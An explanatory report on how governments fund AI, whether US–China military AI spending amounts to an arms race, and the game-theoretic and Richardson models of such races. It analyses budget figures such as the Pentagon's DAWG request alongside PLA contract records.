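# Government funding of AI competition and the risk of military and cyber conflict

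## How governments fund AI, and what an arms race is

Governments pay for research in artificial intelligence (AI) partly for the reasons they pay for other science, such as to improve medicine, create new industries and make public services cheaper. Many also pay because they fear that a rival state will get ahead, and some of the money goes to drones that pick their own targets or to software that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Critics argue that this spending pushes rivals towards a conflict none of them wants, while supporters argue that falling behind is more dangerous.

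Almost all current AI uses machine learning. Programmers write a program with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and a training procedure that shifts those numbers a little at a time until the program's answers fit a large set of examples. They do not write out rules for recognising a tank or translating a sentence. The trained program is called a model. Training a model takes data, skilled people, specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and governments can pay for any of these.

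### Six ways for a state to pay

A grant pays a university or firm to do research it has proposed. The state bears the risk, since the recipient doesn't repay the money if the idea fails, and the state usually does not own the results. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and small firms keep the patents on what they invent with federal money, while the government keeps a free licence to use the inventions. Researchers publish many of their other results, so foreign laboratories can read them. Grants make up most of the federal AI funding on public record. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, counts $15.9 billion in grants out of about $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024.

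In a procurement contract, the state buys a defined product or service. The supplier pays for cost overruns if the price is fixed, and the state pays for them if the contract reimburses costs. The state owns the hardware it buys, but it often gets only a licence for software, and the supplier can sell the same code elsewhere. US agencies also use "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules and are well suited to prototypes. These agreements are few but large. Stanford HAI puts their median value at almost $1 million, compared with $150,000 for an ordinary AI contract.

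A prize contest moves the risk of failure onto the contestants. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a desert course fastest. No vehicle finished, so DARPA paid no prize. A year later it paid $2 million to a team from Stanford. Teams generally keep what they build, though the organisers of some contests require them to publish their code.

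State investment funds buy shares in companies, so the state gains or loses money along with the other shareholders. The company owns the technology. China relies heavily on guidance funds, which are state funds that take stakes in firms and attract other capital to sectors the state favours. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

A borrower must repay a loan whether or not the research works, and keeps full ownership if it does. A government that lends to risky technology firms bears the losses when they default but earns only interest when they succeed. The US Department of Energy lent the carmaker Tesla $465 million in 2010. Tesla repaid the loan with interest by 2013, but the department got no share of the company's later rise in value. The department also lost most of the roughly $535 million loan it had backed for Solyndra,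 a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011.

The last form is subsidised computing power. The state builds or rents a supercomputer and lets researchers and firms use it free or cheaply. The state pays for the machine and bears the risk that its chips become outdated before they are put to good use. Users risk mainly their own time, and they normally keep their results, sometimes on condition that they publish. In Europe and Central Asia, the number of state-backed AI supercomputers rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

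### From a budget request to money spent

News reports often give one number for what a government "is spending" on AI. In the United States, that number may come from any of several stages of the budget process, and the amounts at these stages can differ by billions of dollars.

The president opens the process with a budget request, due on the first Monday in February, for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October. Congress may then pass an authorisation, which permits a programme and gives guidance on how much it should get (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process*, 2012). Neither the request nor the authorisation provides money. That takes an appropriation, a law that gives an agency budget authority, meaning permission to enter into agreements that bind the Treasury to pay (Saturno and Lynch, *The Appropriations Process*, 2023). The agency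 then signs contracts and awards grants (obligations), and the Treasury pays the bills as they fall due (outlays), sometimes years later.

Suppose a president asks for $10 billion for military AI. Congress authorises $9 billion and appropriates $6 billion. In the first year the Pentagon signs contracts worth $5 billion and pays out $2 billion. All five figures are correct, but they measure different stages of funding, and the February headlines about the president's request would use the $10 billion figure.

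Saturno and Lynch note that once Congress has appropriated money, the executive branch generally may not spend more or less than that amount, or use it for another purpose. Most of the gap between requested and actual spending therefore arises before the appropriation. Some of it arises because a budget request can include money from reconciliation that Congress never approves. Reconciliation is a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority, outside the yearly appropriations.

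Contract announcements need the same caution, because "worth up to" describes a ceiling and the agency may order far less. European records typically list the maximum value of long-term purchasing agreements, so Stanford HAI presents its European and American totals separately.

### Public money beside private money

According to Stanford HAI, US federal agencies put about $5.9 billion into AI in 2024 through grants, contracts and other transaction agreements. Private investment in American AI was almost fifty times as much in 2025, at $285.9 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan up to $828 billion in capital spending (buildings and machines) in 2026, and compares this with the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year.

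No plausible correction would close a gap this large, although the figures do not measure quite the same thing. Some of the $828 billion goes to warehouses and rockets. On the public side, the federal procurement database leaves out classified contracts, and the cost of the AI in a new aircraft is hard to separate from the cost of the rest.

In the United States, a government grant is unlikely to change how much computing power goes into the leading commercial models. Public money has more effect on weapons and on basic research with no product in sight, because firms have little reason to spend their own money on either. Weapons have almost no lawful buyers except governments. In China, private AI investment was only $12.4 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), so government guidance funds make up a far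 larger share of the total than public money does in the United States.

The balance could also shift if private money runs out. Four of the five American firms spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) expects that strategic rivalry would then put governments under pressure to keep the market from failing.

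### Technology race or arms race

Much of this money, public and private, pays for dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military purposes. Bego calls the term "somewhat ill-defined" and treats it as a spectrum. Commercial cloud services that armies also rent are near one end. Targeting software for drones is near the other, though even that might help an oil company monitor remote installations. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) borrows two questions from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that sort such technologies better than a yes or no: whether an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. General-purpose AI is a hard case on both, because its military and civilian uses look alike and it is spreading everywhere.

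A technology race is a contest in which states or firms speed up research because arriving first, or not arriving last, is valuable. An arms race is a narrower contest in which rival states build up weapons in response to each other. Most scholars who have examined the matter think AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though politicians and journalists often call it one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found broad agreement on this point, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Electrifying its factories makes a country stronger, including in war, but that is not an arms build-up.

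Scharre also applies a numerical test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this test, two or more rivals are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time. Normal growth is 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race is above 10 per cent and sometimes 20 to 25. Scharre found about $5 billion of AI-related research in the Pentagon's budget for 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the total, and concluded that there was no arms race. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent.

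This second argument is weaker than the first because Wallace's test concerns growth, and a small share can grow very fast. Britain and Germany raced before 1914 in one class of weapon, the battleship, so it makes sense to look for an AI arms race in particular weapons and their budgets too. Hatz also reports that scholars who reject the "arms race" label for AI as a whole accept that a technology race in AI could contain an arms race in its military applications. A figure from 2020 cannot settle whether it now does, because that depends on current budgets.

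Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object to the word "race," arguing that a race has a finish line and AI has none. A lead also erodes as competitors catch up. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson still grant that a lead is worth having, and the definition of a technology race requires only that.

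### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

The standard explanation for why two states would both fund a race that both would rather avoid comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. In the table below, states A and B can each restrain or accelerate their military AI programme. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B; higher is better.

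| | B restrains | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A accelerates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by accelerating. If B accelerates, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by accelerating. A therefore does better by accelerating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both accelerate and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising to restrain does not help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise, whatever it expected the other to do. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes an autonomous weapons scenario with this structure, in which a defence minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to a limit.

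Suppose the other payoffs stay the same but racing ahead alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because systems built in a hurry are also dangerous to their owner.

| | B restrains | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A accelerates | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to restrain if B restrains, but still prefers to accelerate if B accelerates. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and the worse outcome of mutual acceleration, and which one occurs depends on whether the two sides trust each other to restrain. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A on average and acceleration is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when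 *p* is above one half.

The more valuable mutual restraint is, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a stag hunt because racing could lead to war, loss of control over the system, or a coup by whoever commands it. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for being left behind. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

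They also show how the good outcome can be lost. Washington might put the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent, but see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if Washington abstains. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build out of fear of China.

Their case covers superintelligence and does not carry over to every drone or targeting program, where the shared danger is smaller and an edge over the rival may be valuable. The payoffs may even follow a third pattern, which game theorists call deadlock. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both act unsafely earn more in each round than two who both act safely. Mutual caution earns more overall only when the risk that unsafe players build up can exceed about 13 per cent. Much of the argument about whether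 states can stop racing is therefore about the payoffs, and above all about how dangerous each government believes the technology to be.

### The security dilemma

The games assume that each side's preferences are known, but real governments have to guess them. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, and the other state responds in kind. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces the term to John Herz in 1950 and its best-known analysis to Robert Jervis in 1978, who modelled it as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. No world government can enforce agreements between states, so even a state that only wants to keep what it has must allow for the possibility that its neighbour wants more.

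In Scharre's example from the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much.

Scharre, drawing on the political scientist Charles Glaser, notes that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake. It may deter an attack, and some states are better off arming even when they know the rival will follow. Arming does harm when the rival's response cancels the gain and leaves both sides poorer or facing a more dangerous kind of war.

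Jervis argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that two conditions ease the dilemma: defence has the advantage over attack, and each side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Dual-use AI makes the second condition harder to meet. From outside, a state-backed computing centre looks the same whether its chips are training a weather model or a system for choosing targets, so a rival's cautious military planners will prepare for the targeting system.

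## What the United States, China and other states spend

Whether the competition in AI includes an arms race in particular weapons depends on what states now spend on those weapons. The figure that has drawn the most attention is the Pentagon's request to Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. DAWG, an office for drones and autonomy, received $225.9 million the year before. By early December Congress had not approved the increase, and the bills under consideration would provide only a small part of it.

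### The DAWG request in Congress

DAWG took over from Replicator, a programme the Biden administration started in 2023 to buy thousands of drones cheap enough to lose in combat, mainly for a possible war in the Pacific. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025. DAWG focuses more on software, especially programs that coordinate many different drones at once.

The request is 24,070 per cent above DAWG's 2026 funding, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The percentage is so large mainly because the 2026 figure covers one small, new office. The army, navy and air force also pay for drones from their own budgets, and the Pentagon's 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across the department. The DAWG request is about four times that $13.4 billion, which would still be an unusual increase for one year.

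Only $1 billion of the request was in the base budget, the part that Congress funds every year. The Pentagon hoped to get the other $53.6 billion, or 98 per cent, through reconciliation. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that the department has more freedom over when to commit reconciliation money, and that such money suits one-off increases and fast-changing technology. *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, an opinion article in Defense One, adds that DAWG does not have enough contracting officers, lawyers and programme managers to commit such a sum in twelve months, and that reconciliation would give it up to five years.

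The choice also made the request depend on a bill that Congress might never pass. President Trump first demanded the full reconciliation package, with $350 billion for defence, in June. In July House Republicans offered a framework with $60 billion for defence, and the House adopted a budget resolution, the first step in reconciliation, by two votes. The Senate held no such vote before the November midterm elections, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026). On 12 November Trump urged Senate Republicans to move the package before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

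Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, has said that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen" but left room for a smaller one, according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026). On 23 November Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that writes the defence spending bill, said that Congress was out of time for reconciliation. *Coons: Congress 'Out Of Time' To Do Reconciliation* (Beinart, 2026) reports that he expects total defence funding to end up closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion Trump wants.

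The House Appropriations Committee put $1 billion for DAWG in its ordinary appropriations bill, the same as the base request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposed an additional $3 billion, spread across the military services. If the $3 billion comes on top of the base request, as the word "additional" suggests, the total would be $4 billion, which is about 18 times DAWG's 2026 funding and 7 per cent of the Pentagon's total request for DAWG.

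The Senate draft funds a larger share of other reconciliation requests than of DAWG's. It moves nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion, about a fifth, into the regular budget, but less than 6 per cent of DAWG's $53.6 billion. The administration wanted $43.4 billion in one-time money for long-term missile contracts, and the draft provides $40.6 billion for such contracts. The United States used up large stocks of missiles in its 2026 war with Iran, and the senators evidently considered replacing them more urgent than expanding an office for autonomy.

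| Stage | Amount for DAWG | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 funding | $225.9 million | Provided |
| Fiscal 2027 request, base budget | $1 billion | Awaiting Congress |
| Fiscal 2027 request, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | No reconciliation law |
| House appropriations bill | $1 billion | Not law |
| Senate appropriations draft | $3 billion extra | Not law |

Only the first row is settled. Congress started the fiscal year with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that froze Pentagon spending levels until 11 December, as Hadley (2026) explains in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*. On 8 December appropriators published another stopgap, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which would extend the freeze to 19 March 2027, with exceptions that include several billion dollars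 for submarines. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released matching text with two full-year bills, one for military construction and veterans and one for Congress's own costs, but not the main defence bill. Unless an exception covers DAWG, the office would run at roughly its 2026 rate for almost half the fiscal year.

Congress is also advancing a defence authorisation bill, which would provide no money itself. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is also dated 8 December. Congress has had less trouble with authorisation than with funding. In September the Congressional Research Service (2026) found that the House wanted to authorise $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon had requested for selected weapon systems, while the Senate committee matched the request.

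### The dispute over one-time money

Senate appropriators object to the request's method as well as its size. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that firms expand research and production when they expect steady orders, and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" do not create that expectation. It adds that a stopgap law extends ordinary programmes but not those funded through reconciliation. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of its share.

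Hurst regards some delay as an advantage, because the Pentagon can wait to spend until something worth buying appears. Waiting makes sense for drone software that may be obsolete within a year, but it is less helpful to a manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory. The 50 per cent figure does not separate money that officials chose to hold from money they were too slow to commit, so it does not show whether the delay is an advantage.

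The Pentagon also counted on reconciliation to fund its Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to makers of critical technology. It requested nearly $20.2 billion for the office in 2027, compared with $1.5 billion in 2026, and all but $216 million of the request was to come through reconciliation. The House bill would provide about $2.9 billion for this office and two other industrial programmes combined.

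According to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), military commands usually buy AI software with operations and maintenance money, which also pays for training and repairs, and the Iran war has drained those accounts. The White House's June request for $87.6 billion in emergency funds had no dedicated line for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells military planning software and would gain from the separate line he recommends. But his description of the accounts matters for estimates of military AI spending, because software bought this way is counted in the same totals as jet fuel and engine repairs.

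### Contract ceilings and committed money

Contract records show what agencies buy more accurately than budget requests do. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, covers 1,743 new federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions and start dates between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, about 8% of the contracts' potential value of $91.8 billion.

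The gap has grown with each round of the study.

| Contract start dates | Money committed | Potential value | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

Most of the potential value in the latest round comes from contracts under which the agency prices each order separately and may order far less than the maximum. Agencies have also had less time to place orders under recent contracts. The $91.8 billion is therefore a poor forecast of government spending, although it shows how much agencies could buy without negotiating new contracts.

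The Defense Department signed 1,319 of the contracts, or 76 per cent, and they account for $90.7 billion of the potential value. Denford and colleagues put that at 98.9 per cent of federal AI spending, but the percentage is based on the maximum value of the contracts, not the amount spent. A few very large military agreements could produce such a share even if civilian agencies were spending steadily. The Department of Health and Human Services ranked second, with $138 million in potential value.

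Denford and colleagues sometimes refer to the latest figures as "the 2026 budget", which could mislead because the contracts span 30 months, compared with 20 in the previous round. Committed money rose more than tenfold between the two rounds, but about sevenfold per month. Some of the counts also conflict. The study lists 657 Defense Department contracts in a 2024 sample that contained only 489 in all. Corrections of that size would still leave a very large rise in the totals, but the exact growth rates are less reliable.

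A keyword search also counts the full value of a large computing contract that mentions AI once, and misses a targeting system whose description does not use the term. This may partly explain why the Brookings figures differ so much from Stanford HAI's, which attribute only about $4.5 billion to contracts and other non-grant agreements from 2013 to 2024. The Brookings count also runs into 2026. Both sources show the Pentagon buying more AI, but neither gives a reliable total.

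### Why money does not become weapons at once

Replicator was supposed to deliver several thousand drones within 18 to 24 months. It had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline, according to Steckler's (2026) study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

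Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing and evaluation requirements, integration complexities, and oversight constraints. He uses autonomous drones as his case study because they are among the hardest AI systems to introduce.

Bureaucracy caused many of Replicator's problems. The programme had no budget line and relied on money from the military services, which the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, presented as a way to avoid new bureaucracy. The services then required Replicator to use their existing contracts. A committee drawn from the services chose the aircraft, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical expertise to do so. Two offices managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for the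 munition it carries. The Defense One article attributes more of the problems to the products. Many drones were unfinished or existed only as concepts, others did not work with the military's command systems, and Replicator never obtained software that could control large mixed swarms.

DAWG has its own budget line, which deals with one of these failures. The Pentagon has also put one executive in charge of each group of weapons and abolished its slow formal process for setting requirements. Steckler also sees drawbacks to these reforms. Without an agreed list of requirements, companies may not know what to build. The Pentagon also lost about 8 per cent of its civilian staff in 2025, so fewer people must manage the faster system.

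More funding solves some technical problems only slowly. A small drone can carry only a small battery and a small computer, and the best object-detection models that run on such computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Models also need training data from the places where they will operate. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled. With a larger budget, the Army could pay people to collect and label it, but the work would still take time.

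The Army's use of the Shadow drone illustrates cultural inertia. From 2014 the Army paired Shadows with Apache attack helicopters, treating the drones as extra eyes for the pilots. The pairing did not make units more effective, and some left their Shadows at home when they deployed to combat. The Army still continued it until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and a bigger budget would probably have bought more Shadows. Commanders had reason to report success, and junior leaders had few ways to say that the pairing wasn't working. Steckler's own squadron won an award as the Army's best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for persisting with the project.

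The political obstacles are visible in DAWG's budget, which has varied on paper between $225.9 million and $54.6 billion and may stay near the lower figure until spring. Mass production would require substitutes for Chinese parts, which are not yet available in the necessary quantities. Integrating the new machines means rewriting doctrine and reorganising units, training and supply around them.

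Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight rather than abolish them, because careless use of lethal autonomous weapons endangers soldiers and makes conflict more likely. Weak testing could also slow adoption, since troops will not rely on equipment they distrust.

Steckler thinks a major war with China would remove many of the political and cultural obstacles, but that missing components and trained units would still take time to produce and might come too late. Software can spread faster than drones. An intelligence official said that computer vision, and then a language model, raised the number of targets American staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 5,000. But Steckler thinks faster targeting did not bring strategic success in Iran. A rival that reads only the Pentagon's request would therefore overestimate how many autonomous drones the United States will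 have soon, but could underestimate how quickly it can add AI to systems it already uses.

### The Chinese military's public records

China does not publish a detailed budget for military AI, so outside researchers rely on public records of purchases by its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The largest such study is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers collected public notices of PLA contract awards. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices related to AI and extract the winners, bids and prices, and they checked a sample by hand. They counted a contract if it supported AI or autonomous technology, including data systems, robotics and virtual reality.

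The search produced 2,857 notices from January 2023 to December 2024. 3,789 organisations bid, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers attributed subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, then looked more closely at the 338 organisations with two or more awards.

Eleven of the fifteen biggest suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group ranked highest among the companies. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were "nontraditional vendors", which the study defines as companies that do not report state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, and many advertise products for both civilian and military customers.

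China's leaders have tried for years to open defence work to civilian companies under a policy called military-civil fusion. The awards fit that aim, but McFaul and colleagues do not claim that the policy produced them. Their category of nontraditional vendors is also broad. It includes companies that do not mention state ownership, and the researchers think many of these have indirect or hidden links to the state.

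The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. If the other 767 contracts were worth the same on average, the total would be roughly $730 million over two years, which is small compared with China's military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

The public contract data leave out classified contracts, so they do not show that the PLA spends little on AI. Firms also have a reason to compete for small public contracts, because doing well on one can lead to larger work that the PLA awards by invitation or without competition. These small contracts may therefore be a way into a much bigger market that outsiders cannot see.

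The trend in spending is a little clearer than the level. Some notices from January to April 2023 are missing, so the researchers compared only May to December of each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, or 20 per cent (the study gives 16), and their value rose 12.5 per cent, to $183.2 million. But two data points from an incomplete source are weak evidence, and the same rise could appear if the PLA published more of its contracts.

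An award notice usually gives little detail about the product. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA issues these earlier in procurement to invite bids, and they describe what it wants in far more detail. As with an American budget request, though, the PLA may never buy what it asks for, or may receive something that does not work. The requests also leave out anything the PLA considers too sensitive to advertise. Together, the two sets of records show what Chinese officers are looking for and who supplies at least some of it, but not how much the PLA spends or what its units have in service.

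### China's civilian programmes

Civilian spending is larger and somewhat more open. China's central government budgeted 398.1 billion yuan, about $55 billion, for science and technology in 2025, 10 per cent more than the year before. The published total covers all fields and does not list AI separately. Provinces and cities have their own science budgets.

State investment funds are the best-known channel for AI money. The $184 billion estimate that Stanford HAI cites comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), in which the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined Chinese government and private venture funds. They counted investments in 9,623 AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $19 million per firm and $8 billion a year. Local governments run many of the funds and often want jobs in their own cities as much as national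 strength in AI.

The economists found that government funds tended to back firms with weaker early signs of success than private funds did, but that these firms then grew faster. Private investors often backed the same firms after the state did. If the state's investment attracted some of them, the $184 billion understates the capital that the policy raised. Some would have invested anyway, so the policy did not bring in all of this private money.

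China also pays for computing power. Its national "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project, which began in 2022, builds data centres in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve the richer cities on the coast. By mid-2024, officials put direct investment in the project's eight hubs at more than 43.5 billion yuan, about $6 billion, and total investment linked to the project at over 200 billion yuan. The data centres have many uses besides AI.

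### Europe, Russia, Israel and Asia

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, which it hopes will bring €200 billion into AI. About €50 billion of this is supposed to be public money, and private investors pledged the rest. The European Defence Fund is much smaller, with roughly €1 billion a year for all kinds of military research.

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", a network planned for 2027 that would use AI to connect sensors with weapons. The sum also covers communications and other equipment, so only part of it is AI spending.

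Russia and Israel both use AI in war, but neither publishes a reliable total for military AI spending. Russia set aside about 13 trillion roubles for national defence in its 2026 budget and keeps much of the detail secret. In September 2024, Israel announced 500 million shekels, about $133 million, for the second phase of its civilian AI programme, which runs to 2027. Israeli military intelligence has also built its own targeting software, whose cost is hidden in the defence budget.

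In March 2024, India approved a five-year civilian AI programme worth 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, with computing power as its largest item. India's earmarked military AI fund is much smaller, at around 1 billion rupees a year. South Korea has moved faster, with its government proposing 10.1 trillion won, about $7 billion, for AI across all ministries in 2026, up from 3.3 trillion the previous year.

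### Comparing the figures

| State | Measure | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | DAWG, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Money received, military |
| United States | DAWG, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | Request, military |
| United States | Federal AI contracts, September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | Money committed, mostly military contracts |
| China | Public PLA AI awards, 2023 to 2024 | $535.5 million | Contract prices, where published |
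| China | State funds in AI firms, 2000 to 2023 | $184 billion | Estimate of share purchases |
| China | Central science budget, 2025 | 398.1 billion yuan | Budget, all sciences |
| European Union | InvestAI, public part | €50 billion | Pledge over several years |
| Britain | Digital targeting web | More than £1 billion | Pledge, military |
| Russia | Military AI | No reliable figure | |
| Israel | Civilian AI programme, second phase | 500 million shekels | Programme budget to 2027 |
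| India | Civilian AI programme | 103.7 billion rupees | Five-year approval |
| South Korea | AI across ministries, 2026 | 10.1 trillion won | Budget proposal |

DAWG's $54.6 billion and the PLA's $535.5 million are not a meaningful comparison of American and Chinese spending on military AI, although the first is about a hundred times the second. The American figure is a one-year request that Congress seems set to reject in large part, while the Chinese figure covers two years of contracts that the PLA was willing to publish. Using DAWG's actual 2026 funding instead of the request would put China ahead, but that comparison would be just as meaningless.

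Governments also classify civilian and military spending differently. If a Chinese guidance fund buys shares in a company that makes cameras for both factories and drones, the money counts as civilian investment, but if the Pentagon pays an American company to adapt a similar camera, the contract counts as defence spending. The overlap between civilian and military spending may be especially large in China, where many PLA suppliers also serve civilian customers.

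A yuan also buys close to twice as much in China as its dollar value would buy in the United States, because salaries and many services cost less. China's central science budget is worth about $55 billion at market exchange rates, but roughly $100 billion if it all went on Chinese labour and supplies. Converting every figure this way would overstate how many advanced chips China can buy, because chips trade at world prices. Chinese buyers who have to get round American export controls may even pay more than their American competitors. An accurate comparison would require separate prices for engineers, electricity and chips, and data on how each state divides its spending among them.

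These problems matter less for growth than for levels, since a flawed measure can still show a change if its flaws stay the same. Wallace's test for an arms race uses growth, with a threshold of about 10 per cent a year on both sides. Even the House's $1 billion would more than quadruple DAWG's budget, although some of that could replace money the services would have spent on drones anyway. The value of the PLA's public AI awards grew 12.5 per cent. Both figures pass the threshold, but Wallace's test requires broad spending figures, and these are the budget of one American office and a single year's change in a partial Chinese record. They are consistent with an arms race in military AI, but also with two armed forces starting from a low base and buying a technology that nearly every large organisation is buying.

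## How one state's programme leads its rivals to fund their own

Rising military AI budgets in the United States and China amount to a race only if the two states are reacting to each other. Such a reaction begins when one government announces a programme, often with a large budget and a target date, to attract scientists and firms. Officials in a rival state then have to estimate what the programme will achieve, even though the announced money may never arrive, the most important work may be secret, and nobody can yet know whether the research will succeed. These officials also tend to get more blame for missing a threat than for overstating one. Scientists, firms and military planners who already wanted money for the same field cite the estimate when they ask for it. If the legislature agrees, it funds a counter-programme with its own large budget and target date, which the first government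 then has to assess.

The security dilemma explains why the two governments fear each other, but it leaves out the domestic advocates of a response, who gain from it whether or not the fear is justified.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. Call the yearly military spending of states A and B *x* and *y*. Two equations give the speed at which each changes:

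d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The term *ky* means that A raises its spending faster the more B spends, and *k* measures how strongly A reacts. The term −*ax* slows that rise as A's own spending grows, because taxpayers and other ministries increasingly resist the cost. The constant *g* covers every reason A has to spend that does not depend on B's spending. Richardson had grievances and ambitions in mind, but for AI *g* could also include the hope of building an industry. For B, the corresponding constants are *l*, *b* and *h*.

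Spending stops changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at *x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*). The two states settle at these levels only if *ab* exceeds *kl*. If B spends one extra unit, A eventually adds *k*/*a*, and B then adds *l*/*b* times that amount, so each full round of reactions multiplies the increase by *kl*/*ab*. The increases shrink and add up to a finite total if this ratio is below one, but if it is above one they grow, and spending climbs until bankruptcy, an agreement or a war stops it.

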